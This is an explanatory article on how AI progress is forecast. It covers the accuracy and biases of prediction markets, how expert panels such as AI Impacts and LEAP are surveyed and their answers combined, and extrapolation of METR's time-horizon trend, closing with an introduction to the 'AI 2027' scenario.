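In some markets, traders bet on one event on the condition that another happens. If the condition fails, the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money, so the price is a conditional forecast. In 2000 Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government that would use such markets to guide policy. Voters would decide what to value, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected a better outcome with it than without it.

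The gap between two conditional prices need not equal the effect of the policy. Suppose a law restricting automation would have no effect on unemployment, and there is a 30% chance that AI will displace workers quickly. If it does, unemployment has a 50% chance of passing 7%, and Congress has a 60% chance of passing the law. If displacement is slow, each of these chances is 10%.

Congress then passes the law with a probability of 25%, and in 72% of those cases displacement is fast. The market on high unemployment if the law passes should trade at

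0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.1 ≈ 39%

while the market on high unemployment without the law should trade at about 16%. Both prices are correct as forecasts. Yet anyone who read the difference as the law's effect would conclude that it raises the chance of high unemployment by 23 percentage points, when in fact the law would only be a sign that displacement was already fast.

Traders can price the effect of the policy itself if chance decides whether it goes ahead. The organisers could, for example, let a lottery decide a small share of cases and cancel all trades in the others. Few governments would accept that for an important law. Adding the speed of displacement as a further condition may help, but lawmakers also act on information that traders do not have and cannot list in advance. Metaculus has experimented with conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that the people who might use the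 answers have not done so.

### A million settled questions

The broadest test of accuracy so far appeared in PNAS in October 2026. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University gathered 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects and ten years, with horizons from a few hours to several years. They mainly measured calibration, which was good. Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, as Tabarrok (2026) sums up the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

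The preprint *The knowability of the future* stresses that forecasts become calibrated early, while information is still scarce. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, adds that forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Their accuracy then improved mainly because their discrimination did.

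The exceptions included some of the subjects that matter most to planners. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those in elections. On average, then, a reader should assume that the probability of a technology event is lower than its market price implies. It is hard to say how far this applies to AI, because the technology category covers much more than AI and the bias is an average over years when AI advanced at very different speeds.

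*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares prediction markets' Brier scores with those of other available forecasts, because even useless forecasts can be well calibrated. The markets beat nearly all the other forecasts, including those from an Uppsala University model that predicts deaths in armed conflict. The exception was sports, where the competing forecasts came from other betting markets.

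### Subject and horizon

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked more closely at when a price means what it appears to mean. An early version of the paper used 292 million trades, and the latest uses 353 million, on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. For each subject and horizon, Le fitted the line

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the price and *P* is the probability that the event actually happens. (This *b* has nothing to do with Hanson's.) If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices are calibrated. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so that favourites are too cheap and long shots too dear. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

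Le's slopes for Kalshi translate into the following probabilities for an event whose Yes shares trade at 70 cents, leaving *a* aside:

| Subject | 1–2 days before settling | 1 week–1 month before | More than 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 67% | 77% | 73% |
| Weather | 69% | 73% | 76% |
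| Entertainment | 67% | 72% | 69% |

Political markets stand out because their prices are too cautious at almost every horizon, and Polymarket shows the same pattern. Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides may cancel each other out and keep the price near 50%. On Kalshi, the largest political trades were associated with even more cautious prices, but this result does not hold on Polymarket. Some of the smaller differences in the table are probably noise, since Le estimates that about half of the raw variation between slopes comes from estimation error.

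Prices are also more compressed toward 50 cents when a contract is further from resolution. Averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month out. At 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 75%. The interest traders forgo while waiting for a payout pushes prices in the same direction, but at 4% a year it would take almost two years to open a gap that wide, so it can't fully explain the gap for contracts that last a few months.

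None of this evidence directly measures accuracy on AI questions. Le's six subjects do not include technology, and two-thirds of the Kalshi trades were on sports. Polymarket's technology launches were put in a leftover category with celebrity events and memes, and Le did not analyse that category separately.

### Long shots

Many questions about AI risk concern unlikely events, where even a small error in the price can double or halve the estimated probability. Racetrack bettors are known to overpay for longshots, and political markets have shown the same tendency. Undark (2026) cites a 2008 paper by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien that documented it in US elections. Le's slopes above 1 also suggest this bias, although Le excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

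The evidence is thinner and partly contradictory for contracts priced below 5 cents. The Stochastic Parrot's *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026), an automated analysis, examined 1,493 of Polymarket's most heavily traded markets a week before they closed. Of these, 1,024 had prices under 10%. Their average price was 1.12%, which implied 11 or 12 "yes" resolutions, but about 25 (2.44%) resolved "yes". Chance would not easily produce a gap this large if the markets are independent, but a few surprises with a common cause could account for much of it. The gap also shrinks when prices are measured a month before closing.

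Exchange rules also limit how well prices can reflect small probabilities. Kalshi's contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents, so a contract on an event with a 0.1% chance cannot trade below 1 cent, which is ten times its probability. Kalshi's prices therefore cannot show whether a catastrophe has a 1% or a 0.1% chance.

News can move such prices a long way. When an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship made headlines in May 2026, Polymarket prices implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. By the time the price had fallen to 5%, people had traded about $14 million in shares. Traders could have overreacted at first, or they could have responded sensibly to an outbreak that then failed to spread.

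### Markets against other methods

People who plan around AI mainly need to know whether prediction markets forecast better than the alternatives. The clearest success is in weather. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's forecast of the next day's high had about 10% less error than the best single public forecast, the National Blend of Models, and it did better in six of the seven cities. Between updates, the official forecast also moved four times as far towards the market's forecast as the market's moved towards it, so traders seem to have had the information first.

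Le's finding that weather prices are too extreme in the final two days does not contradict this, because traders can correctly identify the most likely temperature and still be too confident in it.

Weather suits prediction markets unusually well because the question repeats daily, data are plentiful and traders learn the next day whether they were right. Scientific replication is closer to the kind of judgement that AI questions require. *Predicting replicability* pooled projects in which researchers forecast whether published findings would hold up when others repeated the studies. The markets predicted 75 of 103 outcomes correctly (73%) and surveys 68 (66%), but with so few studies the difference could easily be luck (*p* = 0.29). The markets were most useful for spotting failures, as only three of the 31 findings they rated unlikely to replicate did so.

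Skilled forecasters may do better than markets on some questions. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared the probabilities that Polymarket and superforecasters gave to rate rises, holds and cuts before 25 decisions by four central banks (the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan). The superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126 when averaged by meeting. Across 1,756 daily forecasts, the scores were 0.135 and 0.159, and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days.

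Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the company that sells the superforecasters' services, and wrote the comparison to rebut a boast by Polymarket's chief executive. The design is still fair in the most important respect, because both sides forecast the same questions on the same days. The sample is effectively much smaller than 1,756, because each meeting supplied about 70 daily forecasts of a single outcome and central banks tend to change course together. The result is consistent with the earlier IARPA tournament, in which carefully weighted polls of forecasters were more accurate than prediction markets on the same questions.

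*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports on 1,141 markets that the forecasting company Hypermind ran over 12 years. Predicted and observed frequencies differed by less than one percentage point on average. The report is the company's own. Hypermind's markets covered different questions from those on the big exchanges, so "at par" describes similar calibration rather than the result of a head-to-head comparison.

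Market prices can also be combined with other forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the market consensus on actively traded questions. The average of the two forecasts was more accurate than the consensus alone, so the prices evidently did not reflect all the useful information available.

### Whether more money helps

The founders of Kalshi and Polymarket say the sums at stake make their prices accurate. Asterisk tested this claim on markets that closed or traded between January 2024 and March 2026, excluding those with no plausible public use. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no significant relationship among shorter ones.

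Such correlations are hard to interpret because people bet most on questions that interest them, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Decker used Polymarket account records to get around this problem. When traders win a bet, they tend to spend part of the winnings in markets where they were already active. A close election thus sends extra money into New York weather markets if the winners happen to trade in them, and the amount is unrelated to how predictable the weather is. Decker found that the extra money did not change prices, and so did not change accuracy, at least in the short run. People who expect a large market may still invest in better models beforehand, which the test would not detect.

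Very small markets can forecast badly. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases that attracted about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that cases in Germany would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it resolved "yes". A single miss at 3% is weak evidence that the prices were unreliable, but Asterisk reports several such misses and considers the volumes too low for the prices to be credible.

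### What trades on AI

AI makes up a small share of trading on prediction markets. Sports account for roughly 90% of trading volume on Kalshi, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80% on Polymarket. Asterisk found dozens of markets on AI, with about $25 million in volume on questions about which company would have the top model on a given date. For comparison, people traded $238 million on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve.

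The typical contract is a bet on which company will have the best model at the end of the week or month. Votes on Arena, a website where users compare two answers and pick the better one, usually settle it. Other contracts are bets on whether a company will release a named model by a certain date, or whether it will go public. Most last from a few days to several months. Asterisk judges the weekly contracts useless for decisions because they are so short and because AI experts do not consider Arena's votes a credible measure of ability.

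Prediction markets offer many contracts on the economy, but these reveal little about how traders expect AI to affect it. Asterisk counted 1,647 markets on broad outcomes such as recessions and inflation, with $1.25 billion in volume, 85% of it on US interest rates. Most of these markets concern the next interest-rate decision or official figure. A trader who expected AI to raise unemployment sharply by 2030 would find few relevant contracts to buy. If the price of a contract on next month's unemployment figure changed, it would not be clear how much of the change traders attributed to AI.

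Accuracy figures for AI contracts alone are even scarcer. The closest substitute is the PNAS study's finding that platforms overestimate the likelihood of technological events. However, the mathematical proofs of 2026 arrived sooner than most traders had expected. One cluster of surprises doesn't overturn an average for the whole category, but it is a reason not to automatically adjust every AI price downward.

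Even a long record of weekly contracts would be less informative than it looks. If the leading company changes four times a year, a trader who always bets on last week's leader will be right 48 times out of 52, so the market could have an excellent Brier score without anyone foreseeing a change of leader. A planner needs to know how prices behaved in the weeks before those four changes, but four cases a year are far too few to measure calibration.

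### Insiders

Markets on release dates are also vulnerable to insider trading, because many people at the company already know the answer. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose which contracts the employee had traded. A few months earlier, a Polymarket account that had profited from the release date of a Google Gemini model won about $1 million on contracts about Google's most popular searches of the year. Other traders suspected an insider, though a run of good bets cannot prove it. The problem also arises outside AI. Scientific American reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she received the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize.

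Some economists welcome insiders because their trades move the price towards the truth. For AI releases the benefit is modest, since when the price jumps to 95% the night before a launch, the public learns of the launch only a few hours early. Insider trading also harms everyone else who trades. People who suspect that the person on the other side knows the answer will demand a better price or stay away, leaving fewer outsiders whose opinions could inform the price in the months before a launch. An employee with some control over the schedule could do more harm by buying No and then finding a reason to delay the release.

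## How expert panels are questioned and their answers combined

Prediction markets offer few contracts on what AI will do beyond the next few months, so forecasts for 2030 or 2040 come mostly from asking people directly. These forecasts depend on who answers, how the organisers word the questions and how they combine the answers.

### One large survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. Its design shows how such surveys work, though its forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) took part, for $50 or an equivalent reward.

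To keep the survey short, the organisers gave each person a random selection of questions. Each respondent was asked about four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could reach the US Top 40, so each task received about 250 estimates. On questions about timing, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey's headline dates are the years in which the average curve crosses 50%.

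The date when the average probability reaches 50% can be much later than the median respondent's date. Suppose 40% of respondents see almost no chance of an event this century. The overall average cannot reach 50% until the average among the other 60% reaches about 83% (0.5/0.6), so a sceptical minority can delay the date by decades.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every *occupation*, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

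An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow deployment can't explain the 69-year gap between the answers. They do not know what explains it. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have left them with the hardest cases in mind.

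The form of the answer also affects the forecast. A random half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each. The other half received three dates and gave a probability for each. For the task question, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057. The survey can't show which form reflects what people really believe. Probabilities for fixed dates are easier to score, because each becomes an ordinary yes-or-no forecast when the date arrives.

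Wording affects estimates of rare events even more. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity's survival, and its organisers also questioned college graduates. According to Grace and colleagues, the graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two versions of the question. Those who had seen example odds of other unlikely events gave the lower estimates.

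### A standing panel

AI Impacts had run a similar survey in 2022, when the 50% date for all tasks was 2060. The shift to 2047 could in principle reflect a change in who replied, although in 2023 researchers from the two conferences covered by both surveys gave much the same answers as everyone else. A panel largely avoids this problem by repeatedly surveying the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute started one such panel, LEAP, in June 2025. It surveys its members about once a month and plans to repeat some questions annually.

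Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe who took part in the first three surveys:

| Group | Participants | Where the organisers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited authors; authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models; technical staff at well-funded AI companies |
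| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on technology and growth; a standing panel of US economists |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Think tanks that work on AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | The company Good Judgment's list |
| US public | about 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies |

The first four groups make up the 339 experts. The organisers chose people policymakers were likely to consult, whether or not they had a forecasting record. They also took recommendations, asking each recommender for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

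Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public get $8 per survey, with additional prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

### From quartiles to a distribution

When the answer is a quantity, LEAP usually asks respondents for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Respondents should think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile, equal chances of falling above or below the median, and a one-in-four chance of exceeding the 75th percentile.

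A scoring rule for percentiles has to penalise errors unequally. If *q* is the stated percentile, *y* is the outcome and *τ* is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the penalty is

*τ*(*y* − *q*) if the outcome is higher than *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is lower

When respondents estimate a 25th percentile, the penalty is 2.5 if the outcome is ten points above their number and 7.5 if it is ten points below. They get their best expected score by stating the percentile they believe.

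The analysts then fit a curve through each person's three numbers and average the curves, as AI Impacts did. Half of each person's probability lies outside the quartiles, where the analysts assume the curve's shape, so the tails of the combined distribution are less reliable than its middle.

Averaging the curves gives a combined distribution whose variance equals the average variance of the individual curves (people's own uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (disagreement between people). For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. The combined distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53% of the variance due to uncertainty and 47% to disagreement. If every expert's curve had had the same mean, the standard deviation would still have been about 16 points. Across all such questions, the split was almost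 even.

That question also shows how background information can affect a forecast. Respondents saw a baseline of 2% from an early draft of a study, but a later draft put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. The median forecast was therefore nine times the baseline they saw, but only about four times the midpoint of the corrected range. Nobody can tell how many would have answered differently with a better baseline.

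Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. These explanations show what people disagree about. On self-driving taxis, for example, panellists with high forecasts pointed out that the operator Waymo was more than doubling every year, while those with low forecasts argued that success in Phoenix is weak evidence of success in Boston.

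The rationales also expose misunderstandings. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools after finding that panellists had read it in opposite ways. On the Millennium Prize question, people with high forecasts tended to interpret "substantially assist" broadly and people with low forecasts narrowly, so some of their apparent disagreement about AI came from how they read that phrase.

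### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 28% and the median is 15%.

The geometric mean of odds is another common rule. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 0.053, 0.111, 0.176, 0.25 and 9. Their geometric mean is 0.297, which is a probability of 23%.

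Extremising pushes a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the odds of 0.297 become 0.162, or 14%. The table also shows what happens if the fifth expert says 99.9% instead of 90%:

| Rule | Fifth expert says 90% | Fifth expert says 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 30% |
| Median | 15% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23% | 43% |
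| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 14% | 40% |

The median suits a large panel in which some people may be careless or have misread the question, because no single answer can move it far. Murphy and colleagues cite research that found the median performs well in many settings, and they use it for most of LEAP's results.

The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to extreme answers. This helps when forecasters are careful enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, but hurts when they are not. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the whole panel's forecast zero.

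Extremising is useful because averaging underuses evidence that forecasters do not share. Suppose two people start at 50% and each learns a different, independent fact that moves them to 70%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%, but any average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both had instead learned the same fact, 70% would be right and extremising would make the combined forecast overconfident. The Good Judgment Project used extremising successfully in the IARPA tournament.

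Extremising this way also moves the forecast away from 50%, which is often the wrong starting point for questions about AI. If all five experts started from a base rate of 10%, their evidence on balance raised the probability. Extremising away from 10% would raise the 23% to 33%, instead of lowering it to 14%.

The mean is the simplest choice when several probabilities have to add up to 100%. If three people divide their probability among three outcomes as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%. LEAP uses means for such questions.

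A median can also hide a minority view that ought to affect a decision. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $5 million loss, it is worth buying when the probability of that loss exceeds 20%. The five experts' median is below 20% and their mean is above it, so the precaution is worth buying only if the mean is used. Whether to give weight to the fifth expert's 90% forecast depends on why they gave it, which is a good reason to collect rationales.

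LEAP's experts disagreed widely on some questions, which the medians alone don't show. The median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 25% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, but a quarter of experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. Few decisions would suit both a 10% share and a 50% share.

### Differences between groups and within them

Murphy and colleagues compared experts, superforecasters and the public on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly means faster AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%. Superforecasters' answers did not differ statistically from experts' in 69%, and where they did differ, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030,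 the median superforecaster 8% and the median member of the public 12%.

The four expert groups gave similar answers, even though economists have a reputation for doubting AI progress and AI company staff for expecting too much of it. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. Each group had only about 70 to 120 people, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences, but any such differences are probably small compared with those within groups. On self-driving taxis, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 40% or more.

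A reader therefore can't settle the disagreement by choosing which profession to trust. Past accuracy doesn't settle it yet either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### How opinions moved

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, asking about AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each respondent divides 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for that respondent.

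The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares people who answered both times:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as experts did and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. In 2025 superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 "technology of the century" had overtaken it. Among individuals, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

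On average, the experts gave level 8 a probability of 35%, the two levels above it another 35%, and the levels below it 30%. Their average of about 8 therefore does not mean that they agree on electricity as the right comparison. All these forecasts predate the proofs of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

From the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. This date is easy to misread because it is conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the likely year if that happened. The median probability was 80%, so an overall chance of 50% requires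 a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts their overall even-odds date somewhere in the late 2050s.

### Who agrees to answer

Most people invited to these surveys do not take part, and those who do may hold different views from those who don't. In the AI Impacts survey, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer.

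Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions about AI's future. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match humans at every task, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate. Most of the traits the organisers could check had no significant link to forecasts of that date. Region was one exception. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a date 11 years earlier than the others did, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply.

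LEAP requires far more time, and fewer people agree to take part. About 11% of the policy researchers on its recruitment lists participated, compared with 3.5% of the industry staff. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the original invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

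The analysts correct for this by weighting the responses. If affiliation with effective altruism were the only imbalance, each affiliated respondent would get a weight of 0.5 and everyone else about 1.2. The actual weights balance eight traits at once and barely change the results. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. The few company employees who respond may differ from colleagues who were too busy or too cautious to respond.

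Industry respondents also have a financial interest in how the public sees AI, since many own shares in companies whose value depends on expectations of rapid progress. LEAP's best defence against this concern is that their forecasts are similar to those of the other groups. Using the median also limits how far they could skew the result. Industry has a quarter of the weight, so even if all its members gave extremely high answers, the panel's median would only rise to the 67th percentile of the other groups' answers. For AI-assisted work hours, the median would rise from 18% to about 26%.

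Prizes for accuracy should also discourage exaggeration, at least on questions that resolve soon. They can do little to discourage it in forecasts about 2040, which nobody can score for more than a decade.

Excluding industry staff would remove people who have seen unreleased models. Several LEAP panellists already skip questions on which they have inside information. This protects confidentiality and keeps the prizes fair, but the panel's forecasts can then omit the views of those who know most about what is coming.

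## Extending trend lines and writing scenarios

Forecasters can also extend the trend of a measured quantity that has grown steadily. For AI capabilities, they most often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and business people share METR's chart online, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

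### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, its staff or outside experts estimate the length. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

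Models usually succeed more often on shorter tasks. For each model, METR fits the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, and *h* and *β* are constants that METR estimates from the results. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting *P* to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These correspond to a *β* of about 0.8. A planner who needs reliable work should therefore use a much shorter horizon than the 50% figure reported in headlines.

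A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To find a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth forms a straight line. The fit needs many models because two alone can give a misleading rate. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Those two points would imply a doubling every two months.

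Even with many models, the estimated doubling time depends on the trend line's start date. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023.

### From 27 hours to next year

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones had become too easy, and it had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

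The update also included tasks that a program cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If the trend continues, the horizon after *m* months with a doubling time of *d* months is

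27 × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches 2,000 hours (about a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | Autumn 2028 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 190 hours | 1,300 hours | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours | Mid-2030 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year (about seven working weeks versus two) and by a factor of nine after two. The starting point matters less. If the true horizon today were half as long, every date in the last column would be one doubling time later, which is 3.6 months in the first row and seven months in the last.

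Cotra made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised that to a median of 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median. The new tasks differ from the old, so this is an imperfect test of the forecast. Even so, the Opus 4.6 result was a weak basis for a large revision, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

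### What could bend the line

Growth could speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. It could also speed up if long tasks mostly require the same skills as medium ones, so that a model that can keep a month-long project on track could also manage a year-long one.

Slower growth is also possible. Much of the recent gain comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This works best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can multiply the computing power they use for this training only while it is a small part of the total. Forecasters have already overestimated the effect of scaling up this training. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025)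 recalls reasonable arguments that it would bring the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours that month.

The measure can also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This exaggerates some of the earlier growth but can't explain growth since early 2025, when the leading models were already past that range.

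In March, METR (2026) examined other sources of error in its earlier set of tasks:

- About 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the choice of tasks alone could often halve or double a horizon.
- One in five individual timings was off by more than a factor of about three. The longest tasks in noisy data tend to be overestimates, and correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by 30%, or by anything from nothing to 60%.
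- The curve reacts oddly to mistakes on easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have *fallen* from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve would have fitted the results.

The last two errors inflate time horizons most for the most capable models, so they can make growth look faster than it is. Training can also exaggerate growth. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered a key range of a few hours, and that public descriptions of those tasks let companies train on similar ones.

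### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's timings reflect how long tasks take someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code and colleagues. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored by automatic checks.

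*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks and standards of success differ from METR's. If both horizons grew at the same rate, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

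An extrapolated time horizon is best read as a forecast about well-specified software tasks. Predicting when AI will replace researchers or engineers requires further assumptions.

### How "AI 2027" worked

A scenario makes those assumptions explicit by describing a possible future as a series of dated events. The best-known example is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on OpenAI's policy team until 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, which leads to superhuman systems and an arms race between the United States and China.

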